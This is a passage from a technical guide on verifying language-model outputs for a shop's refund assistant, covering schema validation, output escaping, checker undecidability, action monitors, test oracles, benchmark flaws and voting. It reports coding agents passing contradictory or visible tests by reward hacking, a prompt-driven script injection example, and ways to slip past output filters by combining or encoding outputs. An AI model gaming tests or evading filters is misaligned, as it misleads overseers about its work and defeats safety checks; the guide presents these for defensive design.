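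The output can fail to match even a supported schema if the model refuses for safety reasons or reaches its length limit before finishing, as both Anthropic and OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* point out. The shop should therefore run the whole schema as a validator on the finished request, whichever engine produced it.

An output can satisfy its schema and still contain wrong values. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from passages of text, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. GPT-5.4, the top model overall, satisfied the schema in 99.3% of cases but got only 79.8% of the values exactly right, on scores that give complex schemas more weight. In one example, a model described someone as an "American country music artist" where the source supported only "country music artist". The scoring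 is strict, and counts "United States" as wrong if the expected answer is "American", and correct items as wrong if they are out of order. The company behind the benchmark also has a model in the ranking. Neither the strict scoring nor the company's involvement explains away the gap of almost 20 percentage points between satisfying the schema and getting the values right. *LLMStructBench* (2026), which tests extraction from everyday emails, also scores structure and values separately, and its results suggest that changing the prompt can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other.

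### Whether a required format makes answers worse

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that models reasoned significantly worse when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats generally did more damage. Asking for JSON could therefore give the shop well-formed requests but worse decisions.

Geng and colleagues instead found a small benefit from constrained decoding. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, it raised accuracy on school mathematics problems from 80.1% to between 81.6% and 83.8%, depending on the engine. Results on two other reasoning tasks were level or slightly better. They cite Will Kurt's argument that poor prompts and badly designed schemas caused the decline in the 2024 study. Their format put a reasoning field before the answer field, so the model could work through the problem first. But they compared constrained with unconstrained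 decoding, which may not capture any loss of accuracy from asking for JSON.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with constrained decoding. They gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and compared answers given freely, answers to a prompt that asked for a format, and answers to the same prompt with constrained decoding. Across six open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points and constrained decoding lowered it by a further 1.6, so most of the loss came from the request.

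Newer commercial models mostly avoided this problem. Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano did about as well or better when the prompt asked for a format. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) is consistent with this, concluding that the same structured prompt can be harmless to a strong model and very harmful to a weak one. In the one large exception, GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 88.9% to 29.5% when Lee and colleagues forced it to write XML, because it filled the answer field with placeholders instead of solving the problem. The model had no such trouble with JSON, and the researchers suspect that its training on structured output had concentrated on that format.

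The disagreement therefore arises partly because people tested different models and partly because they measured different harms. The evidence suggests that requiring JSON reduces a recent commercial model's performance only slightly, but the effect is worth measuring on a small open model. Lee and colleagues also warn against extending their results to function calls, where the format is part of getting the task right, so requiring JSON may not harm the refund request at all.

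When requiring a format lowers accuracy, the remedy is to let the model reason before it formats its answer. Lee and colleagues had open-weight models answer freely, then convert the answer in a second call. This significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two, but used roughly twice as many tokens. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering helped in 43 comparisons and hurt in 11. Adding a reasoning field to the JSON is a cheaper way to let the model reason first, but Anthropic warns that its models may refuse to fill in a field that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

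### Text that another program will interpret

A request can pass every layer and still do damage in the program that receives it. Suppose the shop adds a free-text "note" field to the refund request, and staff read the notes in a web page. A customer asks the assistant to add a line beginning with the HTML tag `<script>` to the note. The note is a valid string and the refund is correct, so the validator accepts both. When an employee opens the page, the browser runs the line as code with the employee's access.

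This attack is called cross-site scripting, and it is much older than language models. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, lists it in *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* among the consequences of passing a model's output to other software without enough checking. OWASP reasons that a user can influence a model's output through the prompt, so software that trusts the output gives the user indirect access to the systems behind it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre adds that insufficiently checked output can also let an attacker run code on the shop's own servers.

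The defence depends on which program receives the text:

- For a browser, the shop escapes the text, which means replacing characters that have a special meaning with codes for displaying them. The character `<` becomes `&lt;`, and the employee sees the tag as ordinary text.
- For a database, the shop uses a parameterised query. It sends the command with a gap in it and sends the value separately, so that the database never reads the value as part of a command.
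- For a shell, the program that runs typed commands on a computer, the shop avoids building a command line out of the model's text. It starts a fixed program directly and hands over the text as a single argument.

Rejecting suspicious characters is a poor substitute for escaping or parameterised queries. An apostrophe can end a piece of text in a database command, but it also appears in the name O'Brien, so a validator that banned it would raise a false alarm for every customer with that name. Escaping and parameterised queries let the shop accept the name without deciding whether the input is malicious.

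### When a perfect checker can exist

The layers described so far decide their rules exactly, given correct records. The proof by Amer and colleagues mentioned earlier, from a preprint dated November 2026, shows that some rules cannot have an exact validator, however clearly they are stated. Amer and colleagues present their results as consequences of older theorems by Alan Turing, Kurt Gödel and Henry Rice rather than as new mathematics.

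Their main theorem concerns a generator that can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and suitable random choices. Let B be the set of forbidden outputs. B is decidable if there is an algorithm that takes any string at all, always stops, and correctly answers whether the string is in B. In the terms used here, Theorem 1 has two parts:

- A checker with no misses and no false alarms exists if and only if B is decidable.
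- If B is undecidable, every checker gives the wrong verdict on infinitely many outputs. A checker with no misses raises infinitely many false alarms, and a checker with no false alarms has infinitely many misses.

One direction of the first part is immediate. If an algorithm decides B, the shop can use that algorithm as its checker.

For the other direction, suppose we have a perfect checker and want to know whether a string w is forbidden. A checker may use the prompt as well as the output, so we first need a prompt that can lead to w. We run the generator on all combinations of prompts and random choices, in a fixed order, until one produces w. The search ends because the generator can produce every string. We then give the checker that prompt and w, and its answer is correct by assumption. This procedure works for any w and always stops, so it decides B.

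The proof of the second part uses the same procedure with an imperfect checker. If the procedure were wrong on only finitely many strings, a program could list those strings, reverse the verdict on each, and so decide B. No such program exists if B is undecidable, so the procedure must be wrong on infinitely many strings. If the checker has no misses, all of these errors are false alarms.

The theorem applies to anything that computes a verdict, including a guard model. Amer and colleagues prove that for an undecidable policy, even a checker that makes random choices is wrong at least half the time on some output.

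### Form, truth, behaviour and effect

Whether a perfect checker exists therefore depends on the rule. Amer and colleagues consider four kinds of rule, starting with rules about the form of an output. Whether an output contains a banned phrase is decidable, and a simple program can check it in a single pass through the text. Whether brackets are correctly nested, as JSON requires, is also decidable but needs a slightly more capable program.

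Rules about truth are harder to check, and how hard depends on what the statements can express. A rule that forbids all false statements of arithmetic and allows all true ones is undecidable if statements may use addition, multiplication and phrases like "for every number". A program that decided this rule could list all the true statements and only those by testing every statement in turn, but Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such a list. If statements may use addition but not multiplication, an algorithm can decide them all. A program that has the order number and the amount can check the statement "you paid $48 for this order" by looking up one number in one record.

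The third case is what a program does when run. Suppose the assistant writes scripts for the shop's staff, and a checker must decide from the text whether a script will ever delete the order records. For any program M, we can write a script that first runs M without letting it change anything and then deletes the records. The script deletes the records if and only if M stops, so we could use a perfect checker to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this, a result known as the undecidability of the halting problem.

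Rice's theorem extends the argument to almost every rule about behaviour. In the version by Amer and colleagues, a rule is undecidable if it judges programs only by the actions they perform, and if it forbids some programs and permits others. A time limit can make such a rule decidable. For example, a checker can determine whether a script deletes the records within its first million steps by running it for that many steps in a safe copy of the system.

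The fourth case is the effect of a message on its reader. Amer and colleagues imagine a reader with unlimited time and memory who carries out exactly any program a message describes. Deciding whether a message will lead this reader to do harm is as hard as deciding what the program will do, so it is undecidable. No human reader is like this, and Amer and colleagues state that the result is not a theorem about persuasion.

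### How far the theorem reaches

The infinitely many errors may all be on outputs that nobody will ever see. Amer and colleagues show that the theorem sets no lower bound on a checker's average error. For any probability distribution over outputs and any small error rate, such as one in a million, some finite list of strings accounts for all but that fraction of the probability. A checker that passes the permitted strings on this list and blocks everything else has no misses and raises false alarms on at most one in a million outputs. Such a checker exists for every policy, though for an undecidable policy no general method can build one from any given list.

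An average also offers little protection against someone who chooses outputs deliberately. Amer and colleagues put the expected loss per use at α × σ × λ or more, where α is the chance that the user is an attacker, σ is the chance that the attacker gets a forbidden output past the checker, and λ is the minimum cost of such an output. If one customer in 1,000 is an attacker, attackers succeed half the time, and each success costs the shop at least $480, the expected loss is at least 24 cents per customer, however well the checker does on ordinary conversations.

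Real assistants also stop at a maximum length, so they can produce only finitely many outputs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a perfect checker for a real assistant. One exists for any rule, since it could in principle be a table with the right verdict for each output. In practice nobody could write the table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 500 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ sequences of the full length alone.

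Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) show in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, filters on prompts and outputs face severe computational barriers. As Amer and colleagues summarise the result, there may be no efficient filter even where an exact one exists. Filters that rewrite text instead of rejecting it also face barriers.

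Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *LLM Censorship* that filtering outputs by meaning can be undecidable. They also described attacks that would work even against a filter that classified every output correctly. A user can ask for several permitted outputs and combine them into a forbidden one, or have the model write its answer in a code that only the user can read. They concluded that output filtering should be treated as a security problem rather than one that better classifiers will solve.

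These results all concern the worst case, and they don't predict how often a support assistant's checker will fail in normal use. Their practical use is in writing requirements. Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule about meaning or effect state a tolerated error rate for a given pattern of use and a given kind of attacker, because inspecting outputs can't guarantee that the rule is never broken.

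### Stopping an action instead of predicting it

An action monitor, which checks each action a program attempts, can be exact in a case where no checker that reads only the program's text can be. Suppose a member of staff asks the assistant for a script that refunds everyone affected by a faulty batch of headphones. To approve the script in advance, a checker would have to predict every refund it might make. A monitor between the script and the payment software can decide without predicting what the script will do next. It compares each refund request with the order record, then allows the request or stops the script.

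Amer and colleagues prove in a second theorem that, in this situation, an exact monitor exists if and only if an algorithm can decide which sequences of actions are forbidden. If the rule is a list of forbidden actions, the algorithm only has to check whether the next action is on the list. The rule can also depend on what has already happened. For example, a script could split a $480 refund into three payments of $160, each under the shop's $200 limit. A monitor that adds up the refunds on each order would stop the script at the second payment.

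The guarantee holds only if somebody has specified the forbidden actions exactly and the monitor observes every action and can stop each one. A script with a second route to the payment system would escape the monitor. Stopping a script also doesn't undo what it has already done, so the shop could have refunded only 40 of 100 customers.

Monitors lose this advantage when the harm comes from what a text says. If the action is "send this email" and the rule forbids emails that misstate the refund terms, the monitor has to check the email's content before it goes out, which is the same problem any other output checker has.

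### Sorting the refund rules

Each of the shop's four rules contains something a program can decide, and three of them also contain something that needs judgement.

| Rule | What a program can decide | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds only within 30 days of delivery | Whether the date of the request is at most 30 days after the delivery date in the record | Which message was the first request. "These keep cutting out, what can you do?" might be one |
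| No refund above the price paid | Whether this refund and any earlier ones on the order add up to more than the payment in the record | Nothing |
| Statements agree with the published terms | Whether a reply contains the approved wording, or whether a field for the number of days contains 30 | Whether a sentence like "we're always flexible" promises something the terms don't |
| Refunds above $200 go to staff | Whether the amount is above $200, and whether the case is in the staff queue | Whether "that's all sorted for you" tells the customer that the refund has gone through |

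The questions in the last column need judgement because nobody has written down a procedure that settles them for every sentence a model might write. The theorem isn't the reason, since replies to customers are short and nobody has shown that the question about refund terms is undecidable. A crude procedure is easy to write, but it makes both kinds of error. A validator that rejected any number of days other than 30 would wrongly block "your order arrived 12 days ago" and wrongly pass "you have a couple of months".

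The shop can shorten the last column by changing what the assistant may produce. If customers ask for refunds by pressing a button, the website records the date and nobody has to interpret a complaint about the sound. If the assistant inserts the refund terms from a fixed text, a program can compare them character by character. Customers will find this assistant stiffer to talk to, and a person or a guard model must still judge the meaning of whatever it writes in its own words.

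## Tests, reference answers and proofs

A validator can check a refund against an order record because the record already contains the correct amount. Programs, calculations and chains of reasoning often have no such record, so the shop needs another way to obtain a correct answer. The difficulty of doing this is called the oracle problem.

Suppose a manager at the shop asks the assistant for a function that calculates the refund on one returned item when the customer paid partly with a voucher. Under the shop's terms, the voucher lowers each item's refund in proportion to its price, and the shop rounds the result down to the cent. A customer buys $60 headphones and a $20 case with an $8 voucher, and pays $72. The voucher is a tenth of the $80 total, so the correct refund is $54 for the headphones and $18 for the case.

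### Five ways to check one function

A machine-checked proof demands the most work. Someone first writes a formal specification, which states in a logical language what the function must return. Let pᵢ be the price of item i, P the total of the prices and V the value of the voucher. For every order with positive prices and a voucher no larger than the total, the refund on item i must be

rᵢ = pᵢ(1 − V/P), rounded down to the cent.

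A person or a model then writes a proof that the function meets this specification, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step. A proof can cover every possible order. For example, rounding down never raises a refund, so the refunds on a whole order total at most Σpᵢ(1 − V/P) = P − V, which is what the customer paid. But a proof about the formula cannot establish that the formula matches the shop's published terms.

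A reference implementation is a separate program that already does the same job. If the shop's accounting software has handled voucher refunds for years, the manager can run it and the new function on 10,000 past orders and investigate every disagreement. Testers call this differential testing. Suppose the new function splits the voucher equally between the items, refunding $56 for the headphones and $16 for the case. The comparison will expose the fault at the first order with a voucher and items at different prices. It won't expose a mistake that both programs share, or a fault that none of those orders triggers.

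Example tests need only a few correct answers. A tester might work out by hand that each refund should be $36 on an order of two $40 items with an $8 voucher. The equal split passes this test, because the two methods agree when the prices are equal. The order with the headphones would catch the fault, but the tester has to think to use unequal prices.

A property test checks a statement that must hold for every input, so the tester doesn't need to know any correct answers. For example, the refunds on an order must never add up to more than the customer paid. A program generates hundreds of random orders and checks the property on each. If the refund function rounds to the nearest cent instead of rounding down, an order of three $10 items with a $10 voucher will break the property, because each refund comes to $6.67 and the three add up to $20.01 when the customer paid $20. However, a function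 that always refunds nothing would pass this test.

A metamorphic relation describes how the output must change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a particular way. If the customer had bought two $10 cases instead of one $20 case, the total and the voucher would be the same, so the refund on the headphones should not change. If the function splits the voucher equally among the items, the refund rises from $56 to $57.33, which reveals the fault even to someone who doesn't know that the right answer is $54. A function that ignores the voucher would still pass, because it gives $60 both times.

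The table shows which of the three cheaper checks catch each of four faults.

| Fault | Example test (two $40 items, $8 voucher) | Property (total refunds at most the amount paid) | Metamorphic relation (one $20 case becomes two $10 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splits the voucher equally | Passes | Passes | Caught |
| Ignores the voucher | Caught | Caught | Passes |
| Rounds to the nearest cent | Passes | Caught | Passes |
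| Always refunds $0 | Caught | Passes | Passes |

Each check misses at least two of the faults, but together they catch all four, and they cost far less than a proof.

The same methods work when the assistant does the calculation itself in a reply to a customer. If it writes out its reasoning, a checker can examine each step. *Safe* (2025) applies formal verification to each step of a model's mathematical reasoning. But correct steps don't guarantee a correct answer. "Half of $8 is $4, and $60 minus $4 is $56" contains no arithmetic error, but it splits the voucher in a way the shop's terms don't allow.

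### Expected answers that are wrong

A reference program can mislead a tester if the input is invalid. Suppose a generated order applies a $100 voucher to $80 of goods, including a pair of headphones. The accounting software used as the reference might calculate a refund of minus $15 for the headphones, while the new function returns zero. If the shop's website never accepts a voucher larger than the order, the tester can't use this disagreement to judge whether the new function is correct.

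In *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) had two small models write test inputs for programming-contest problems. They ran each input on one program that the contest had accepted and took its output as the right answer. Adding altered copies of the inputs seemed to raise the share of faulty programs the tests caught by 10.6 to 13.4 percentage points. The researchers then removed every test on which the other accepted programs crashed or gave a different output. The improvement shrank to about 2 points on one set of problems and disappeared on the other.

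Most of the disputed inputs were invalid, meaning the problem didn't allow them. Two doctoral students reviewed 300 of them and, by the study's weighted estimate, agreed that 94% were invalid and 3.6% were valid. Agreement between accepted programs is therefore useful evidence that an answer is correct, but not proof, since the programs can also share a fault. Expected outputs supplied by the models were much less reliable. On one set of problems, when three accepted programs agreed on an output, one model's expected output matched it 28% of the time and the other model's matched it 50% of the time.

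Wrong reference answers can also come from the code being tested. If someone shows a model the equal-split function and asks for tests, the model may write one that expects the function's incorrect result of $56 for the headphones. The function passes that test, and would fail it if someone corrected the mistake.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) studied this with five models on three collections of Python tasks. The researchers had models attempt each task ten times and kept at most one faulty program per task, favouring faults that the benchmark's own tests rarely exposed. A model then wrote tests, either in the conversation that produced the faulty code or in a new one containing only the task description. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written from the description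 alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests written after the faulty code.

When the model could see the code, adding the description improved its tests by only 1.9 percentage points on average. Asking the model to reason first, or to review its tests afterwards, didn't close the gap with tests written from the description alone. Writing more tests didn't close it either. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests when told to review its work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults. In many cases, the tests written with the code in view triggered the faulty behaviour more frequently, so they probably missed faults because their expected answers were wrong rather than because their inputs were badly chosen.

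Even the better method missed three quarters of the faults, though the researchers had deliberately chosen hard ones. They also studied only faulty programs, so they couldn't measure how often the two kinds of tests reject correct code.

*On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis, 2026) examines what happens over time to generated tests that enforce a fault, meaning that they pass on the faulty code and fail on the correct code. The researchers inserted artificial faults into 145 past changes to three large Python libraries, SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 write tests for the changed code. Depending on the library, 8% to 17% of the tests enforced the fault, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. After later changes to the libraries, 83% to 91% of the tests that enforced a fault still did so. These tests raise a false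 alarm when a developer fixes the fault.

The faults were artificial and only one model wrote the tests, so the exact rates may not apply to other projects. But Charoosaei and colleagues point to a cause that is built into many test-writing tools. These tools keep a test only if the current code passes it, so they rewrite or discard the tests that would have revealed a fault.

It is therefore safer to hide the code from the model that supplies the expected answer. *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification* (Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) describes a checker that does this. It runs the program on generated inputs, then shows a language model the specification, one input and the program's output, and asks whether the output is right. For the shop, the model would see the terms, the order and the figure $56. The checker's verdicts were up to 39% better, on a standard measure of classification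 accuracy, than those of a model that read the code directly. But the checker discards inputs that crash the program, because either the input or the program could be at fault, so it can miss a fault that crashes the program only on certain valid orders.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Tests also go wrong in the other direction, and the best-documented cases come from benchmarks for coding models. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of a problem and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix. Hidden tests check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. OpenAI released this set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems.

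OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems. OpenAI chose the ones that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of at least 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed.
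- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked things the description never mentioned. One description covered a single bug, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems in the audit, not to the whole benchmark. A test that rejects correct solutions makes a problem look hard, so an audit of hard problems will find more of these tests than a random sample would. The audit found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The true share may be higher, because the audit didn't cover the other 362.

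OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decisions, classifying 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their review found 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so the estimate leaves out any flaws the filter missed. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and, according to The Decoder, did not name a replacement this time.

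Some of the broken tasks had the opposite flaw, with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged this the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Weak tests may help explain how the best models reached a pass rate of 80.3%, which would be impossible if 30% of the tasks were broken and no model could pass them. Memory is another possible explanation. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly call for, and the model recalled it from the software's release notes in its written reasoning.

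The shop manager could easily write a test that is too narrow. A test that requires the new function to call a helper named `voucher_share` will reject a function that calculates every refund correctly without that helper. A test should check only what the specification requires, which here is the refund amount.

### When the generator works towards the tests

Coding agents usually run the tests themselves and revise their code until it passes. This is useful, but it makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is correct, because the agent may have fitted the code to those particular tests.

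Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured the difference on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a program that reads JSON to an operating system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The visible tests check features one at a time. The hidden tests check combinations of the same features, which the specification also requires. In a database task, for example, visible tests might cover joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test does both in one query. The researchers define the gap as

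Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed).

Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the hidden tests varied widely. With Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the gap between visible and hidden pass rates was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on how the agent searched for a solution. Gaps were larger on bigger tasks. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract) for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Giving agents more attempts didn't reliably help.

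The figures are good evidence that visible tests overstate quality, but weaker evidence about why. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving the goal behind it. That seems too strong, because an agent that tried to build the database without gaming the tests, but couldn't make its features work together, would produce the same gap.

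*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) isolated the cause better by making the tests contradict the specification, so that an agent could pass only by violating it. The instructions told the agent to put the specification first and to stop and report any contradiction. GPT-5 still passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks altered to have one wrong expected answer, and 54% of those altered so that two tests contradicted each other. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming-contest problems, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one wrong answer. These are 2025 models, so the rates may not describe current ones.

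On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% with loosely worded instructions to 1% with the strictest wording. Giving it a formal way to hand the task to a person lowered its rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but the same option lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero, though the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

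The shop can combine these approaches by giving the agent some tests and hiding others. The hidden tests should include orders with several conditions, such as a voucher, a sale price and an earlier partial refund. They also need replacing over time, because they soon stop being hidden if the manager reports each failure to the agent and asks it to try again.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of its logic. A model can therefore suggest any number of proofs, and the wrong ones waste time but can't get a false statement accepted unless the checker has a bug. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a system that works this way, with a language model proposing the steps of a proof and an established verifier checking them.

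However, the statement being proved may not mean what its author intended. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that sorts the elements at positions 0, 3, 6 and so on in a list and leaves the others alone. It should turn [5, 1, 3, 2] into [2, 1, 3, 5]. The paper's formal specification requires that the output contain the same elements as the input, that the elements at those positions be in order, and that the other elements stay where they were. If someone forgot the first requirement, a program that writes zeros at every third position could have a valid proof, because its output, [0, 1, 3, 0], meets the other two.

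Yang and colleagues tested how well six models write such specifications for 164 short programming problems. Each model received a description and a correct program, and wrote a specification for Rocq, a widely used proof assistant. A specification passed if a model could prove that the specification accepted all the correct examples (about 756 per problem on average) and could not prove that it accepted any of ten wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 46 specifications (28%) passing, compared with 15% for GPT-5 and 1% for DeepSeek-V3.1.

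The other 72% of Gemini's specifications weren't necessarily wrong, because the same model also wrote the proofs, and it completed them for only 50 of the 164 when it worked from specifications written by experts. Yang and colleagues stress that a successful proof is reliable evidence, while a failed one may reflect a bad specification or a weak prover. Many attempts also failed because they weren't valid Rocq code, which is a much safer kind of error than a specification that compiles and means the wrong thing. However, the models had a correct program to work from, which the shop's manager doesn't have.

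CLEVER, a stricter benchmark from 2025, requires a model to write a specification and a program, and to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. Yang and colleagues report a success rate of 0.621%. Newer models probably do better on both benchmarks, but an improvement on CLEVER could come from better proofs as well as better specifications.

Translation is also a weak point when the program is in an ordinary language such as Python. *Neuro-Formal Verification* translates the developer's intention, the program and the libraries it uses into a formal language before proving anything. The paper does not call the result end-to-end verification, because no proof covers all of these translations. Users have to review them and correct any that misrepresent the original.

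### Policies translated into logic

Some commercial products apply the same idea to written policies. *VERAFI* (2025) describes Automated Reasoning checks, part of Amazon's Bedrock service, as implementing an approach in which a language model translates a policy into logical rules. The rules are written in a format for SMT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical statements can all be true together.

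Suppose the shop's 30-day limit becomes the rule "if a customer is eligible for a refund, then at most 30 days have passed since delivery". A customer writes on day 38, and the assistant replies, "Yes, you can still return them." A checker of this kind would translate the reply into "eligible" and "38 days have passed". The solver finds that these can't both be true under the rule, and the checker rejects the reply.

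The solver's reasoning is exact, but its verdict depends on both translations. If the model had written 40 days into the rule, the solver would still give the right verdict on day 12 and day 41, but would wrongly accept a refund on day 35. *LEANGUARD* (2026) mentions research on detecting incorrect translations that leave the solver's verdict unchanged. The solver also can't determine what a vague reply like "we're always flexible" means.

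Rules about the order of events are easy to get subtly wrong. The shop requires staff to approve any refund above $200 before the money goes out. A translation that only requires approval at some point would let staff approve the refund a day after the payment. Temporal logic, which describes what must happen over time, can express the difference. But Quansah and Bonnah (2026) note in *NeuroNL2LTL* that neural translators into this logic produce fluent formulas with no guarantee that they are correct. Their system uses a formal verifier both to train the translator and to filter its output.

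A vendor's accuracy figure for a policy checker is only a claim until someone independent has reproduced it. Buyers also need to know what the figure covers. If it measures the solver's verdicts on rules that experts had already corrected, it is weak evidence of how well the product translates a new policy. The shop would need to test the whole process on its own policy terms and its assistant's replies, including the borderline cases in its specification.

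*LEANGUARD* avoids part of the problem by checking tool requests rather than sentences. It uses the proof assistant Lean to prove that its checking procedure admits a request only if the policy allows it, given the system's current state and earlier actions. This suits refund requests, which already come as structured data. The guarantee assumes trusted inputs and covers only compliance with the formal policy, so somebody has to review that policy first.

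Reading formal rules is difficult even for people who work with them. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) examines policies that determine who may use which parts of a cloud system. Language models explained these policies fluently, but their reasoning about what the policies permitted was too imprecise to rely on. The paper presents a tool that derives a formal description of the permitted requests, has a language model simplify it, and falls back on the formal version if the simplified one differs too much. On the hardest part of a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%.

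For the refund rule, a program could list every number of days for which the formal version allows a refund. If the list runs from 0 to 40, the head of customer service can see the mistake without reading any logic.

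## Voting among several outputs

Voting requires neither a reference answer nor a formal rule, and the outputs can come from one generator or several. It suits questions with short answers that can't be looked up in a record, such as whether a customer who writes "These keep cutting out, what can you do?" is asking for a refund.

### How a vote works

Suppose the shop asks a model this question five times, requesting a yes or no each time, with the temperature above zero so that the outputs can differ. A program discards anything that is neither yes nor no and counts the rest. A majority rule picks the answer with more than half the votes. A margin rule requires the winning answer to lead by a set number of votes. With a margin of three, a 4–1 vote settles the question but a 3–2 vote doesn't. If no answer qualifies, the system abstains, meaning it draws more samples or passes the case to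 staff.

Researchers call majority voting among one model's answers self-consistency, after a paper by Wang and colleagues (2023). *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) describes it as the standard approach in competition mathematics and traces its justification to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the number of voters grows.

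Yes-or-no answers are easy to compare, but other answers need a rule for which ones count as the same. A model asked five times how long customers have to request a refund might answer "30 days", "thirty days", "one month", "30 days from delivery" and "30 days from purchase". A program that compares characters finds five different answers. A program that extracts the number of days finds four votes for 30, but it ignores the difference between delivery and purchase, which give different deadlines.

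Someone has to write the rule for when two outputs count as the same, and that rule is part of the vote's specification. The rest of the specification is to accept the answer that most samples give. If the prompt includes the shop's terms, the samples may reflect them. Otherwise, the verdict rests only on what the models learned in training.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Let n be the number of voters, which is odd, and p the probability that each one is right. If the voters err independently, the majority is right with probability

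P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. Take five voters who are each right 80% of the time. Exactly three are right with probability 20.5%, exactly four with probability 41.0%, and all five with probability 32.8%. The majority is therefore right 94.2% of the time, after rounding.

Now suppose that on 10% of messages all five voters are wrong together, perhaps because every model mistakes an indirect request for a complaint. On the other 90%, each voter errs independently one time in nine. Each voter is still right 0.9 × 8/9 = 80% of the time. The majority is right on 98.8% of the messages in the second group, or 89.0% of all messages. More voters can push the 98.8% towards 100%, but overall accuracy cannot exceed 90%.

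Each voter's accuracy is the same in both cases, so the shop can't use it to tell which case applies. The table shows how often each split occurs and how often the majority is right for that split.

| Vote | Independent errors: how often | Majority right | Shared errors on 10%: how often | Majority right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 32.8% | 99.9% | 59.9% | 83.3% |
| 4–1 | 41.6% | 98.5% | 31.3% | 99.8% |
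| 3–2 | 25.6% | 80.0% | 8.8% | 88.9% |

With shared errors, a unanimous vote is less reliable than a 4–1 vote, because every shared mistake is unanimous. Suppose the shop sends all 3–2 votes to staff. If the voters err independently, staff will see 88% of the cases in which the majority is wrong, but with the shared errors they will see only 9%. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar model with nine voters, but lets the voters' error rate during a shared failure take any value instead of fixing it at 100%.

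*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors. It is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. In the example ρ is 4/9, so the five voters are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more voters with the same correlation cannot raise that figure above 1/ρ, or 2.25. The formula compares how much the share of votes varies, so it is a guide to the diminishing returns from adding voters, not to the accuracy of the vote.

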